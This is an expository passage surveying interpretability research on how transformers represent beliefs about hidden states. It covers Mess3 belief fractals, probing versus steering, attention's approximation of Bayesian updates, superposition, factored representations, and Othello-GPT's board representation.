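The general rule does both steps at once. Let $T^{(z)}$ be the matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting token $z$. With the belief written as a row vector $\eta$, and $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones, the new belief is

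$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(z)}}{\eta\,T^{(z)}\mathbf 1}.$$

The order of the tokens matters. A followed by B gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), while B followed by A gives (0.593, 0.355, 0.052). A model that only counted tokens could not distinguish these sequences.

Each token also maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted triangle. The triangle for A reaches into the corner for state 1, and the triangles for B and C reach into the other two corners. The next token does the same to the result, so each small triangle contains three smaller ones. After many tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Researchers can look for this unusually detailed shape inside a trained model.

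### Why the next token is not enough

A belief state determines the probabilities of the next token, but different beliefs can give the same probabilities. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", but because the observer cannot tell whether the process is about to emit its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The two beliefs give different probabilities for the token after next, which is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01" but has only a one in four chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10".

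A network trained only to predict the next token therefore benefits from representing the two cases differently, because the difference will affect a later prediction. The argument is strongest for recurrent networks, which pass a single state from one step to the next and cannot recover what they discard. A transformer can recompute that information from the earlier tokens, so Shai and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that transformers also represent the full belief state. They expect to find it somewhere in the layers at each position, though not necessarily in the last layer.

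### The fractal in the residual stream

They trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer and a 64-dimensional residual stream on ten-token sequences from Mess3. They then recorded the activation $a$ at each position for every possible input, calculated the correct belief $b$, and fitted a linear function $b\approx Wa+c$. The fitted function identified a plane in the 64-dimensional space, and the activations projected onto that plane formed the predicted fractal.

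A fit to a known shape can produce that shape by accident, so the researchers ran controls. A function fitted on 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the sequences. The fit then sent every activation to the middle of the triangle. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture and the random starting weights do not explain it.

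None of these controls shows that the model represents beliefs and not just next-token probabilities. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that, in Mess3, each is a linear function of the other. A model that represented only next-token probabilities would therefore contain the same fractal.

Shai and colleagues' second process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and starts again. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities, so the process can be used to test whether a transformer represents the beliefs or just the predictions. Distances between beliefs explained 95 percent of the variation in distances between their representations, compared with 31 percent for distances between next-token predictions.

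However, Shai and colleagues found this arrangement only when they joined the activations from all the layers into one vector, and no single layer contained it. They expected the last layer to lose distinctions that do not affect the next token. The result shows that the information is spread through the network. But no component of a transformer takes in all the layers at once, so the result does not show that any later step uses the information as a belief.

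Training did not have to produce a linear arrangement, since someone at a research event built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A large model also cannot represent every belief in full, because a simplex for a thousand hidden states needs 999 dimensions. A model can use fewer dimensions if the data come from several independent processes and it tracks each one separately, as in *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026).

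*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tests the idea on text that looks more like ordinary writing. One language model wrote documents while the researchers steered it through eight hidden states arranged in a ring, and a second model trained on the documents. A linear probe recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's belief from the second model. A comparison model with as much exposure to the eight states, but no information about how one leads to the next, had an $R^2$ only about 0.08 lower. The probe therefore mostly detected recognition of the current state from recent text, which becomes easy once the process has stayed in one state for a while.

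### Changing the belief inside the model

Shai and colleagues did not test whether their model uses the plane they found. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, with the same trained Mess3 network. They moved activations along the plane towards a chosen belief and compared the model's new forecast with the one Bayes' rule gives for that belief.

A probe trained with the ordinary linear fit that Shai and colleagues had used decoded beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0001, but moving activations along its plane barely changed the forecast. The best probe trained with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, decoded beliefs less precisely, with an error of 0.004, but steered the forecast almost exactly as predicted. Its steering error was about a hundredth of the ordinary probe's.

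To see why the better decoder can be the worse guide, take a direction along which activations have variance $v$ and covariance $c$ with the belief. When the probe uses the activations' principal components as its axes, its weight on that direction is

$$w=\frac{c}{v+\lambda/n},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 5 and a covariance of 0.5, and another has a variance and a covariance of one hundred-millionth. Without a penalty, the weights are 0.1 and 1, so the probe relies mostly on a direction in which the activations hardly vary. Setting $\lambda/n$ to 0.001 leaves the first weight almost unchanged and reduces the second to 0.00001.

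Distributed alignment search chooses directions by their effect on the output. The plane it found was almost at right angles to the ordinary probe's plane and 29° from the ridge probe's. The search and ridge planes both steered well and allowed fairly accurate decoding of the belief, so the fractal does correspond to something the output depends on, although the ordinary probe found a different plane. More data would not have helped, because Emneby and colleagues used every possible sequence of up to eight tokens. Choosing the ridge penalty by decoding accuracy would have selected the ordinary probe's inert plane. They chose it by steering success instead, so the ridge result is a best case.

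Emneby and colleagues intervened at the end of the network, where only the output step remains. Because beliefs and next-token probabilities are interchangeable in Mess3, their test shows that the output depends on this information, but it doesn't show that earlier layers compute with a belief. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) patched beliefs in small transformers trained on sequences from interacting agents. The patched model predicted the next token of the counterfactual sequence almost as well as the unpatched model predicted the next token of its own sequence. Blending the two beliefs in different proportions also worked, which suggests that the model has learned a general relation between beliefs and predictions.

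Balcells and colleagues come closest to separating beliefs from next-token probabilities. They prompted six pretrained language models with 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model, using 40 different processes, most designed so that the belief contains more than the next-token probabilities. When they replaced the belief in the last third of the layers with a different one, the models' forecasts moved towards those implied by the new belief. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. The effect could still come from the part of the belief that determines the next-token probabilities. When they steered only along directions that leave those probabilities unchanged, later layers carried the change forward, but they could not establish whether it affected later predictions.

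### How attention approximates the update

The exact rule is recursive, since each new belief depends on the previous one. An attention layer processes all positions in parallel, so it cannot use its result at one position to compute the next. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this constraint.

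Attention treats each earlier token as a separate piece of evidence. It starts from the belief of an observer who has seen nothing and adds one correction per token. The correction from token $z_s$ at position $s$ is the difference that this token alone would make to the belief at the current position $d$:

$$\Pr(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\Pr(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$. Older tokens say less about the current state. Moving to each of the other two states with a probability of $x$ amounts to picking one of all three states at random with a probability of $3x$ and otherwise staying put. After $n$ steps, what a token revealed still holds with a probability of $(1-3x)^n$, so the corrections shrink by that factor.

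Their main example has $\alpha=0.6$ and $x=0.15$, so the factor is 0.55 per step. A single A raises the probability of state 1 from 0.33 to 0.60, a correction of 0.27. After two A's the sum is $0.33+0.27+0.15=0.75$, while the exact rule gives 0.73. After three, the sum is 0.83 and the exact value is 0.79. Adding the corrections separately gives repeated evidence too much weight, because an observer learns less from the second A once the first has made state 1 likely.

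The trained model's weights closely matched this account. The vectors that the head moves for the three tokens pointed to the corners of a triangle. Its attention weights hardly depended on which token was at a position, and they fell with distance by a factor of about 0.55 per step. Attention weights must add up to one, but the correction factors do not, so the model compensated through the lengths of the vectors it moved. For example, the first position received unusually high attention from the second, and its vector was correspondingly short. Only one prediction failed. The embeddings at the first two positions lay along the expected line but pointed the wrong way, and Piotrowski and colleagues do not know why.

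After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the one for exact beliefs. The feed-forward layer then stretched some regions and compressed others to produce the correct shape. It can do this because the mapping from the summed corrections to the belief is nonlinear but uses only information already at that position. Both fractals appeared under PCA, so the low-variance directions that made the ordinary probe's results misleading could not have produced them.

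The theory also predicts that one head is not enough when $x$ is above one third, because $1-3x$ is then negative. At $x=0.5$, for example, the process always leaves its current state, so a token that points to state 1 is evidence against state 1 one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so a single head cannot add corrections with alternating signs. One-head models learned an incomplete version of the geometry and predicted less well. Two-head models learned the full geometry, with the heads moving vectors in opposite directions, one covering odd distances and the other even distances.

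The predicted and learned fractals after attention matched best for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match worsened gradually outside that range, probably because adding separate corrections is a poor approximation when each token is strong evidence. With Shai and colleagues' settings, for example, the first A adds 0.52 to the probability of state 1, and a second A would raise the sum to 1.29, above the maximum for a probability. A feed-forward layer could still map such a value to a proper belief. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open how the feed-forward layer computes its part and how several layers would divide the computation.

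### Longer training

Shai and colleagues stopped training after a million steps. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 models of the same design, each with about 142,000 parameters, for 10 million steps on the same Mess3 data. He measured the error of a linear probe for beliefs and how far the model's prediction loss exceeded the ideal observer's. As training continued, the fractal became visibly sharper and both measures fell smoothly, roughly as a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in training reduced them by a similar factor.

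One model was trained further, to 100 million steps. Its probe error stopped falling, began to rise and then seemed to level off. If the model were approaching the exact beliefs, the error should have kept falling. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the model was approaching something slightly different, since a transformer of fixed size cannot express the exact beliefs.

Imagine that the exact beliefs are at 0 on a line, the nearest arrangement the model can reach is at −0.1, and training starts at 1. As the model moves steadily towards −0.1, its distance from 0 shrinks, reaches zero as it passes, and then grows to 0.1. In more dimensions, let $\gamma(n)$ be the model's activations after $n$ steps, $r$ the arrangement it is heading for, and $\delta$ the gap from $r$ to the exact beliefs. If the squared distance to $r$ falls as $An^{-E}$, with $A$ and $E$ positive constants, the squared error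 against the exact beliefs is

$$An^{-E}-2\,(\gamma(n)-r)\cdot\delta+\|\delta\|^2.$$

Early in training, the first term dominates and gives the power law. At the end, only the last term remains, which is the plateau. In between, the middle term can push the error below the plateau if the model passes close to the exact beliefs.

Farrugia-Roberts proposed this explanation about 50 million steps into training, after the error had changed direction, and predicted the plateau before it appeared. The explanation accounts for the general shape of the curve, but a simple version fitted to the data did not match it in detail, and only one model was trained for that long.

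Prediction and representation improved together in these runs, but this is only a correlation. Better representation might improve prediction, or some other change in the weights might improve both. Probe error is also an imperfect measure of the representation the model uses. In Emneby and colleagues' comparison on the same process, the most accurate probe found a plane that had almost no influence on the output.

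### Evidence for a common cause

In Mess3, a token's position matters because the hidden state keeps changing. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) uses data in which position gives no such clue. Each example has one cause, which can take two values, and two effects, each of which matches the cause with probability $p$. The three appear as tokens in random order. On the island, an entry might list the season, the level of the river and the colour of the grass. A high river and green grass both suggest the wet season, and the model may have to predict either effect from the other before the season appears.

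With $p=0.8$, one sign of the wet season makes the odds 4 to 1. Two signs make them 16 to 1, and two conflicting signs leave them even. The logarithm of the odds is convenient because independent pieces of evidence add. One sign contributes $\lambda=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so two matching signs contribute $2\lambda$.

The researchers used three sets of symbols and gave each its own $p$ (0.7, 0.8 and 0.9). For one set, they never trained the model to predict the cause after both effects, so a model could make that prediction only by applying what it had learned from the other two sets. They trained 45 transformers, each with two layers and 4,051 parameters. On the untrained combinations, the models' predictions were about ten times further from the correct probabilities than their predictions overall, but far better than a random baseline.

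Only one of the two attention layers was useful, and it roughly averaged the tokens seen so far. The embeddings of "wet season", "high river" and "green grass" would share a direction, with their opposites pointing the other way. Averaging two matching signs gives the same position along this direction as one sign alone, and averaging two conflicting signs gives zero. This belief coordinate therefore has only three values, which show which way the evidence points but not how much of it there is.

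The final normalisation sets the size of the belief coordinate. Each embedding also contains a part that identifies the variable (season, river or grass), and these three parts sum to zero once their average is removed. The average of any two is then minus half of the third. This average points away from the variable still to come, so it indicates which variable to predict next. It is also shorter than the part for a single variable, so after two observations normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges the belief coordinate. If the identifying parts made up almost the entire vector, its length would be half what it was after one observation and the log-odds would double, as Bayes' rule requires. In Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified truth model, normalisation also sets the model's confidence.

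The same mechanism explains the weaker performance on the untrained combinations. The belief coordinate was in the right place for these combinations, but the vector's squared size shrank only 67 percent as much as in the other sets, so the log-odds after two matching signs fell short of $2\lambda$. Several small misalignments between components caused the difference.

To test whether the models use the coordinate, Mohammadpour and Franke moved activations along it after the attention layer. A belief about a common cause should affect predictions of both the cause and the unseen effect, in a fixed relation:

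$$\Pr(\text{effect}+)-\Pr(\text{effect}-)=(2p-1)\,\big[\Pr(\text{cause}+)-\Pr(\text{cause}-)\big].$$

With $p=0.8$, raising the probability of the wet season to 80 percent should raise the probability of green grass to 68 percent. The models' two predictions moved together approximately as this relation requires, and the match was closest when $p$ was 0.9. The same push also moved the prediction of the cause further after two effects than after one, by the factor that normalisation predicts. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce results that match such specific numerical predictions.

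The cause in this experiment is hidden only some of the time, because its token appears in every example and the models train directly on predicting it. In the original island diaries, the seasons never appear, and Mohammadpour and Franke leave that case to future work. The models also cannot learn which variable is the cause. The data would look the same if the river determined the season and the season determined the grass, so the models track the pattern of dependence between the variables.

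## How several concepts share one activation space

The toy models of belief mostly tracked one hidden state at a time. A language model has to track many things at once, such as a text's language, topic and speaker, in a residual stream of fixed width.

Suppose the island also has a volcano that is either restless or quiet throughout a diary. A model could store a probability for each of the four combinations of season and volcano, which is called the joint form. This takes three dimensions, because the four probabilities must sum to 1. In the factored form, the model stores one belief about the season and another about the volcano in directions at right angles, which takes only two dimensions. The model could also use overlapping directions, which is called superposition. It can then represent more variables than it has dimensions, but the variables interfere with one another.

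The choice between a joint and a factored representation hardly matters for two variables, but for five variables with three values each, the joint form needs $3^5-1=242$ dimensions and the factored form needs 10.

### Overlapping directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies overlap between concepts in a very small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. Unlike a transformer, it has no attention and does not read or predict sequences of tokens.

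The input $x$ is a list of numbers called features. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter one, $h$, and expands it again:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. If two directions are not at right angles, activating one feature also changes the output for the other, which is called interference. Without the ReLU, interference always increases the loss by more than representing the extra features reduces it. The ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. Two features can therefore share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the network fails only when both are active.

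Five features fit into two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon. If each direction has length 1, a feature at full strength adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output and subtracts 0.81 from each of the other two. The ReLU sets negative outputs to 0, and a negative bias can remove the 0.31 if the vectors are made longer to compensate. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes out as 1 and the other four as 0, but a feature at half strength comes out as 0.28. Errors can be much larger when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both at full strength, both come out as 0, while feature 2, which lies between them, comes out as 0.45 although it is absent.

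Storing more features than there are dimensions helps a network only if the features seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, meaning each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90 percent it kept all five, in a pentagon. Two or more features are active in about 26 percent of inputs at 80 percent sparsity, and in 8 percent at 90 percent.

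The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a layer grows exponentially with its width, so in wider layers the tighter limit is the number of features active at once. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width nearly proportional to the square of the number active at once.

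Beliefs about hidden states are not sparse in this sense, because a model has some belief about the season on every day of the diary. Huang and Hahn (2026) tested a closer case with the same kind of autoencoder in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*. They divided 40 features into two groups of 20 and allowed at most one feature per group to be active, so each group resembled a variable with 20 possible values. With 12 dimensions available, each group's features overlapped within their own five-dimensional subspace, and the two subspaces were at right angles. The values of one variable can therefore be in superposition while variables that are active at the same time occupy subspaces at right angles to each other.

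### Five processes behind one token

*Transformers learn factored representations* tests whether transformers separate variables in this way when nothing in the tokens marks them as separate. Five hidden processes run side by side, three of which are Mess3 processes with three possible outputs each. The other two, called Bloch Walks, have four outputs each, and their state is a point in a disc instead of a list of probabilities. At each step, the generator merges the five outputs into one token. There are $3^3\times4^2=432$ combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433. Token 347, for example, could stand for the outputs 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The model has to learn from the statistics of the sequences that some tokens share an output.

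What an observer knows about each process varies in two dimensions, so the counts of 10 and 242 apply here.

The factored form loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent. This means that once an observer has seen the tokens so far, learning the state of one process would reveal nothing more about the others. On the island, it means that

$$\Pr(\text{season},\text{volcano}\mid\text{diary})=\Pr(\text{season}\mid\text{diary})\,\Pr(\text{volcano}\mid\text{diary}).$$

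Suppose each diary entry is one symbol that records both the weather and whether the volcano is smoking. Smoke has a probability of 0.8 if the volcano is restless and 0.2 if it is quiet, and the season and the volcano's state both start at fifty-fifty. After one entry of rain and smoke, a wet season and a restless volcano each have a probability of 0.8. The probability of both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two separate beliefs are enough to reconstruct all four joint probabilities.

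Now suppose the diarist is careless and half the time writes one of the four symbols at random. After the same entry, the probability of a wet season and the probability of a restless volcano are each only 0.65, and the probability of both is 0.445, more than $0.65\times0.65=0.4225$. If the season is wet, the entry is more likely to be genuine, which raises the probability of a restless volcano to 0.68. The factored form loses this connection because it stores only the two values of 0.65.

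Processes can be conditionally independent even when one influences another through its visible output. For example, smoke could depend on whether it rained, because the entry shows the rain and an observer can take it into account. In one version of the experiment, each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of earlier processes in a chain, and the model again used about ten dimensions.

### What the trained models did

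The main model had four layers and a width of 120. A linear function could recover all five beliefs from its activations, but this doesn't distinguish the two forms. A linear function could also recover the beliefs from the joint form, because the probability of one state of one process is a sum of joint probabilities.

The researchers therefore counted how many principal components were needed to explain 95 percent of the variation in the last layer's activations. The count should be 10 if the activations have the factored form and 135 if they have the joint form. The joint form has 242 dimensions, but some of them vary too little to add to the count. The count was about 100 for the untrained model and 11 for the trained one.

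Researchers found the subspace for each process by varying its outputs while keeping the other four processes' outputs fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they shared few directions. This does not show that the subspaces were at right angles, because two lines at 45° also span two dimensions. A direct measure of overlap fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of processes, though only in the two main directions of each process. The subspaces were approximately but not exactly at right angles.

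The separation began in the token embeddings, which had about 12 substantial dimensions. Identifying the output of each of the five processes takes 12 dimensions, two for each process with three possible outputs and three for each process with four.

The transformers factored their beliefs even when they had room for the joint form. The joint form needs 242 dimensions, which don't fit in a model of width 120 but do fit in one of width 480, and models of both widths used the factored form. So did models trained on sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of 8. Recurrent networks also tended toward the factored form, but less sharply.

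The output step may explain part of this preference. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Logits are log probabilities up to a constant, so the ideal logits vary in at most 12 dimensions. A model that kept only what it needed to predict the next token could therefore look factored in its last layer. The experiment cannot rule this out, because beliefs and next-output probabilities are again interchangeable. The researchers also did not intervene on the subspaces, so they have not shown that the model uses each one separately.

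### Data that do not factor

To break conditional independence, the researchers trained models on data with between 0.1 and 50 percent of tokens replaced at random. The best predictions then require the model to represent connections between the processes, and the factored form cannot store these connections.

At every noise level, the models compressed their activations to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5 percent noise, the activations stayed close to the factored form. With 10 percent or more, the models later added dimensions, and they added more at higher noise levels. Even with half the tokens replaced, the final activations resembled the factored form more than the joint one.

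The paper concludes that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring, meaning they tend to find factored solutions even when the data favour another kind. Early training is consistent with this, since the models adopted a form that limited their predictions and left it only gradually. But the models may simply learn whatever reduces the loss most before they learn finer corrections. The separate beliefs probably provide most of the improvement, while the connections between processes require many more dimensions for a smaller gain. Even without noise, the model passed through a stage with fewer than ten dimensions, so a low number of dimensions early in training is not specific to factoring. Data in which the connections mattered as much as the separate beliefs would test the bias better.

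### From five processes to natural text

In the noise-free experiment, every token reveals one output from each process, but words are seldom so informative. If the diarist wrote only "gloomy" for rain, smoke or both, the entry would make the beliefs about rain and the volcano depend on each other, because learning that the volcano was quiet would make rain more likely. Many words are ambiguous evidence about several variables, so natural text probably satisfies conditional independence only approximately. The noise experiments suggest that weak dependence would leave the factored form mostly intact, but the paper does not measure how strong the dependence is in real text. Its argument about large models is that the joint form of many variables would need more dimensions than any realistic width provides.

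Some variables also matter only in certain texts. For example, a passage usually comes from either an online discussion or an instruction manual, not both. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, trained a transformer on sequences that each came entirely from one of two Mess3 processes. The model had to infer both which process was active and its hidden state. In theory, the triangle of beliefs for each process should grow or shrink with the probability that the process is the source. A linear map recovered this geometry with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. Once the source is clear, the triangle for the other process shrinks almost to a point. With many such sources, a model could let their subspaces overlap with little interference, because few would be active together. The experiment did not test this, since it had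 only two sources.

Related features may also overlap because the interference between them is useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to reproduce which of 10,000 common words occurred in passages from Wikipedia. Words that often occur together had overlapping directions, so "December", for example, helped the network to reconstruct "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle, because neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages. The network was more likely to form such arrangements when its narrow layer was very small or when it was trained with weight decay. Elhage and colleagues had found that features that occur together lie at right angles where possible, and otherwise side by side. Natural data may therefore produce overlap between features that are active at the same time.

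Superposition and belief geometry predict different results when a network has more dimensions than it needs. If features overlap only because dimensions are scarce, the overlap should disappear in a wider network. Prieto and colleagues found this with 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring. Narrow autoencoders arranged the features in a circle, those with six to ten dimensions used opposite pairs, and one with 12 dimensions gave each feature its own direction. In the belief account, similar beliefs should stay close together at any width because they lead to similar predictions. The transformers of width 480 support this, since their activations stayed in about as few dimensions as those of the smaller models. However, these results come from different tasks, since an autoencoder has to reproduce every feature exactly, while a transformer only has to predict the next token.

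Huang and Hahn looked for separate subspaces in GPT-2 small. Without using labels for the variables, their method rotates the activations and divides them into subspaces so that each activation has close neighbours within every subspace. They then patched one subspace at a time in tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out, including the missing-name task. If a variable has its own subspace, patching that subspace should have most of the effect. They scored this concentration from 0, when the effect is spread evenly over all the subspaces, towards 1, when it is confined to one. The average was 0.71, compared with 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.56 for subspaces built from a sparse autoencoder's features. The subspaces therefore correspond fairly well to variables that affect GPT-2's output. But the method requires the subspaces to be orthogonal, so it cannot show whether the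 ones GPT-2 uses are orthogonal or overlap somewhat.

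## Board positions inferred from lists of moves

A board game gives a transformer dozens of variables to track at once, and the moves so far determine all of them exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. Their model, Othello-GPT, receives the names of the squares where players have placed discs and predicts the next square. Its input contains no board, colours or rules, so any representation of the board must come from training.

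Othello has an 8-by-8 board with lettered rows and numbered columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in an unbroken straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

Suppose Black opens on C5. White's disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies on C6, and the disc on D5 turns white again because it now lies diagonally between white discs on C6 and E4. The model's input is only "C5 C6", which doesn't include D5, although the disc there has changed colour twice.

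### Finding and editing the board

Othello-GPT has eight layers and about 25 million parameters, which is large for a toy transformer. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on only about 140,000 championship games. The random-game version's top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the championship version and 93.29 percent for an untrained network. To test for memorisation, they retrained the model without any games that open on C5, a quarter of the possible games. The retrained model's error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

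They then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time at every layer, not much better than the 27 percent error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, small networks themselves, reached an error of 1.7 percent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, points out that a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong about 25 percent of the time on the untrained network, so the trained model must have done much of that computation.

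Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the board by changing its activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour. They repeated the change at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the old colour from information the edit had missed. After "C5 C6", for example, Black can play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If D5 were black instead of white, D6 would become illegal, and B7 and F3 would become legal. A model that uses the board to predict moves should change its predictions in the same way.

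They made 1,000 such edits and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have got the right moves from memorised games. The example above is one of these boards, since White's reply has to flip something. On these boards, the model averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit.

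### Why the labels decided the answer

Linear probes had done poorly at predicting whether each disc was black or white, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found a linear representation by instead labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes on the same model reached 99.6 percent accuracy, compared with 75 percent for colours.

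In the example game, C5 is black after both moves, but its label changes. After the first move it is White's turn, so C5 is "yours". After the second it is Black's turn, so C5 is "mine".

Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The colour is then

$$c=m\,s,$$

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $s$ along separate directions. A black disc gives the pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and a white disc gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets add up to (0, 0), so no linear function can separate them, just as none could separate true from false before normalisation in Ravfogel and colleagues' simplified model. A nonlinear probe can multiply $m$ by $s$, which explains its success with colours. The linear colour probes still did better than chance because they could recognise empty squares.

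The relative labels also suit the task. A legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, whichever colour the player has. With "mine" and "yours", the model can use one set of rules for both players instead of needing a separate set for each colour.

The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a square's "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream at each layer, and the model's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left only 0.02 errors. Thus the model uses these decodable linear directions to make its predictions.

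Nanda and colleagues warn against assuming that a model uses the variables people find natural. They imagine a neuron whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravity uses squared distance. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on a constraint puzzle represents the groups of cells that the constraints apply to, rather than each cell separately. A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variables.

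### From moves to a board, and from the board to moves

Empty squares are the easiest to identify, because a square stays occupied once someone has played on it. The first attention layer passes along which squares have appeared in the input, and a probe applied after that layer separates empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy.

Ownership is harder because it depends on every earlier flip. An ordinary program would update the board after each move, up to 60 times in a game. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and no layer can use its own output from the previous move. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) presents evidence that the model combines many local rules instead. For example, one neuron implements the rule that if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the player who made that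 move. The rule doesn't depend on who owned the discs before, so it sometimes gives the wrong answer, which later layers correct.

Once the model has computed most of the board position, other neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal, such as an empty square followed by one of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for these neurons in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5 (counting from 0), the trees explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45 percent. They limited each tree to four questions in a row, so they may have missed neurons that follow longer rules.

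Replacing the rule-based neurons with their decision trees kept the model's predictions accurate, but removing the neurons made the predictions much less accurate, especially in layers 5 and 6. For each square, Singh and colleagues also chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, and removed only the neurons for one of them. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when the other pattern did.

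The contrast was clearer for the 48 squares outside the central 4-by-4 area. The move's probability fell below 1 percent of its original value in 7.7 percent of cases for the targeted pattern and 0.8 percent for the other. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe, but without them the model usually still gave the move much of its original probability, so it must have other ways to recognise legal moves.

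Late in the game, the model also does not always compute the whole board before the legal moves. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues found positions where the correct legal moves became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board, and these positions became more common as the game went on. With few empty squares left, simpler clues may be enough to identify the legal moves. The model still used its board representation, because editing it in the second half of the game left an average of only 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edits.

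Singh and colleagues looked for a second copy of the board. At the end of layer 5, they removed the directions their probes used and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 percent, which is chance level for three labels. So there was no second linear copy at that point, although there could still be a nonlinear one.

### What would count as a world model

Researchers disagree about whether Othello-GPT has a "world model", partly because they define the term differently. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) defines it as an internal state that changes in approximately the same way as the hidden state of the process generating the data, and that determines the model's predictions. The probes and edits are good evidence that the random-game version has a world model in this sense. The edits on unreachable boards are especially convincing because the model must combine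 the squares in a way it never encountered in training.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested other architectures in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, training seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the same games. With the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1 percent of the time. They also tested whether a linear map could turn one model's activations into another's. When they fitted the map using matching positions from the same games, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of 74 to 93 percent with the second model's actual activations on random games. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes provided.

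However, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each, and 24 to 38 percent of their top predictions on random games were still illegal. The models may be similar because they encode simpler information, such as which squares the players had already used. The study shows that many architectures can learn to predict legal moves, but it is only weak evidence that they share an accurate representation of the board.

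### Many local rules

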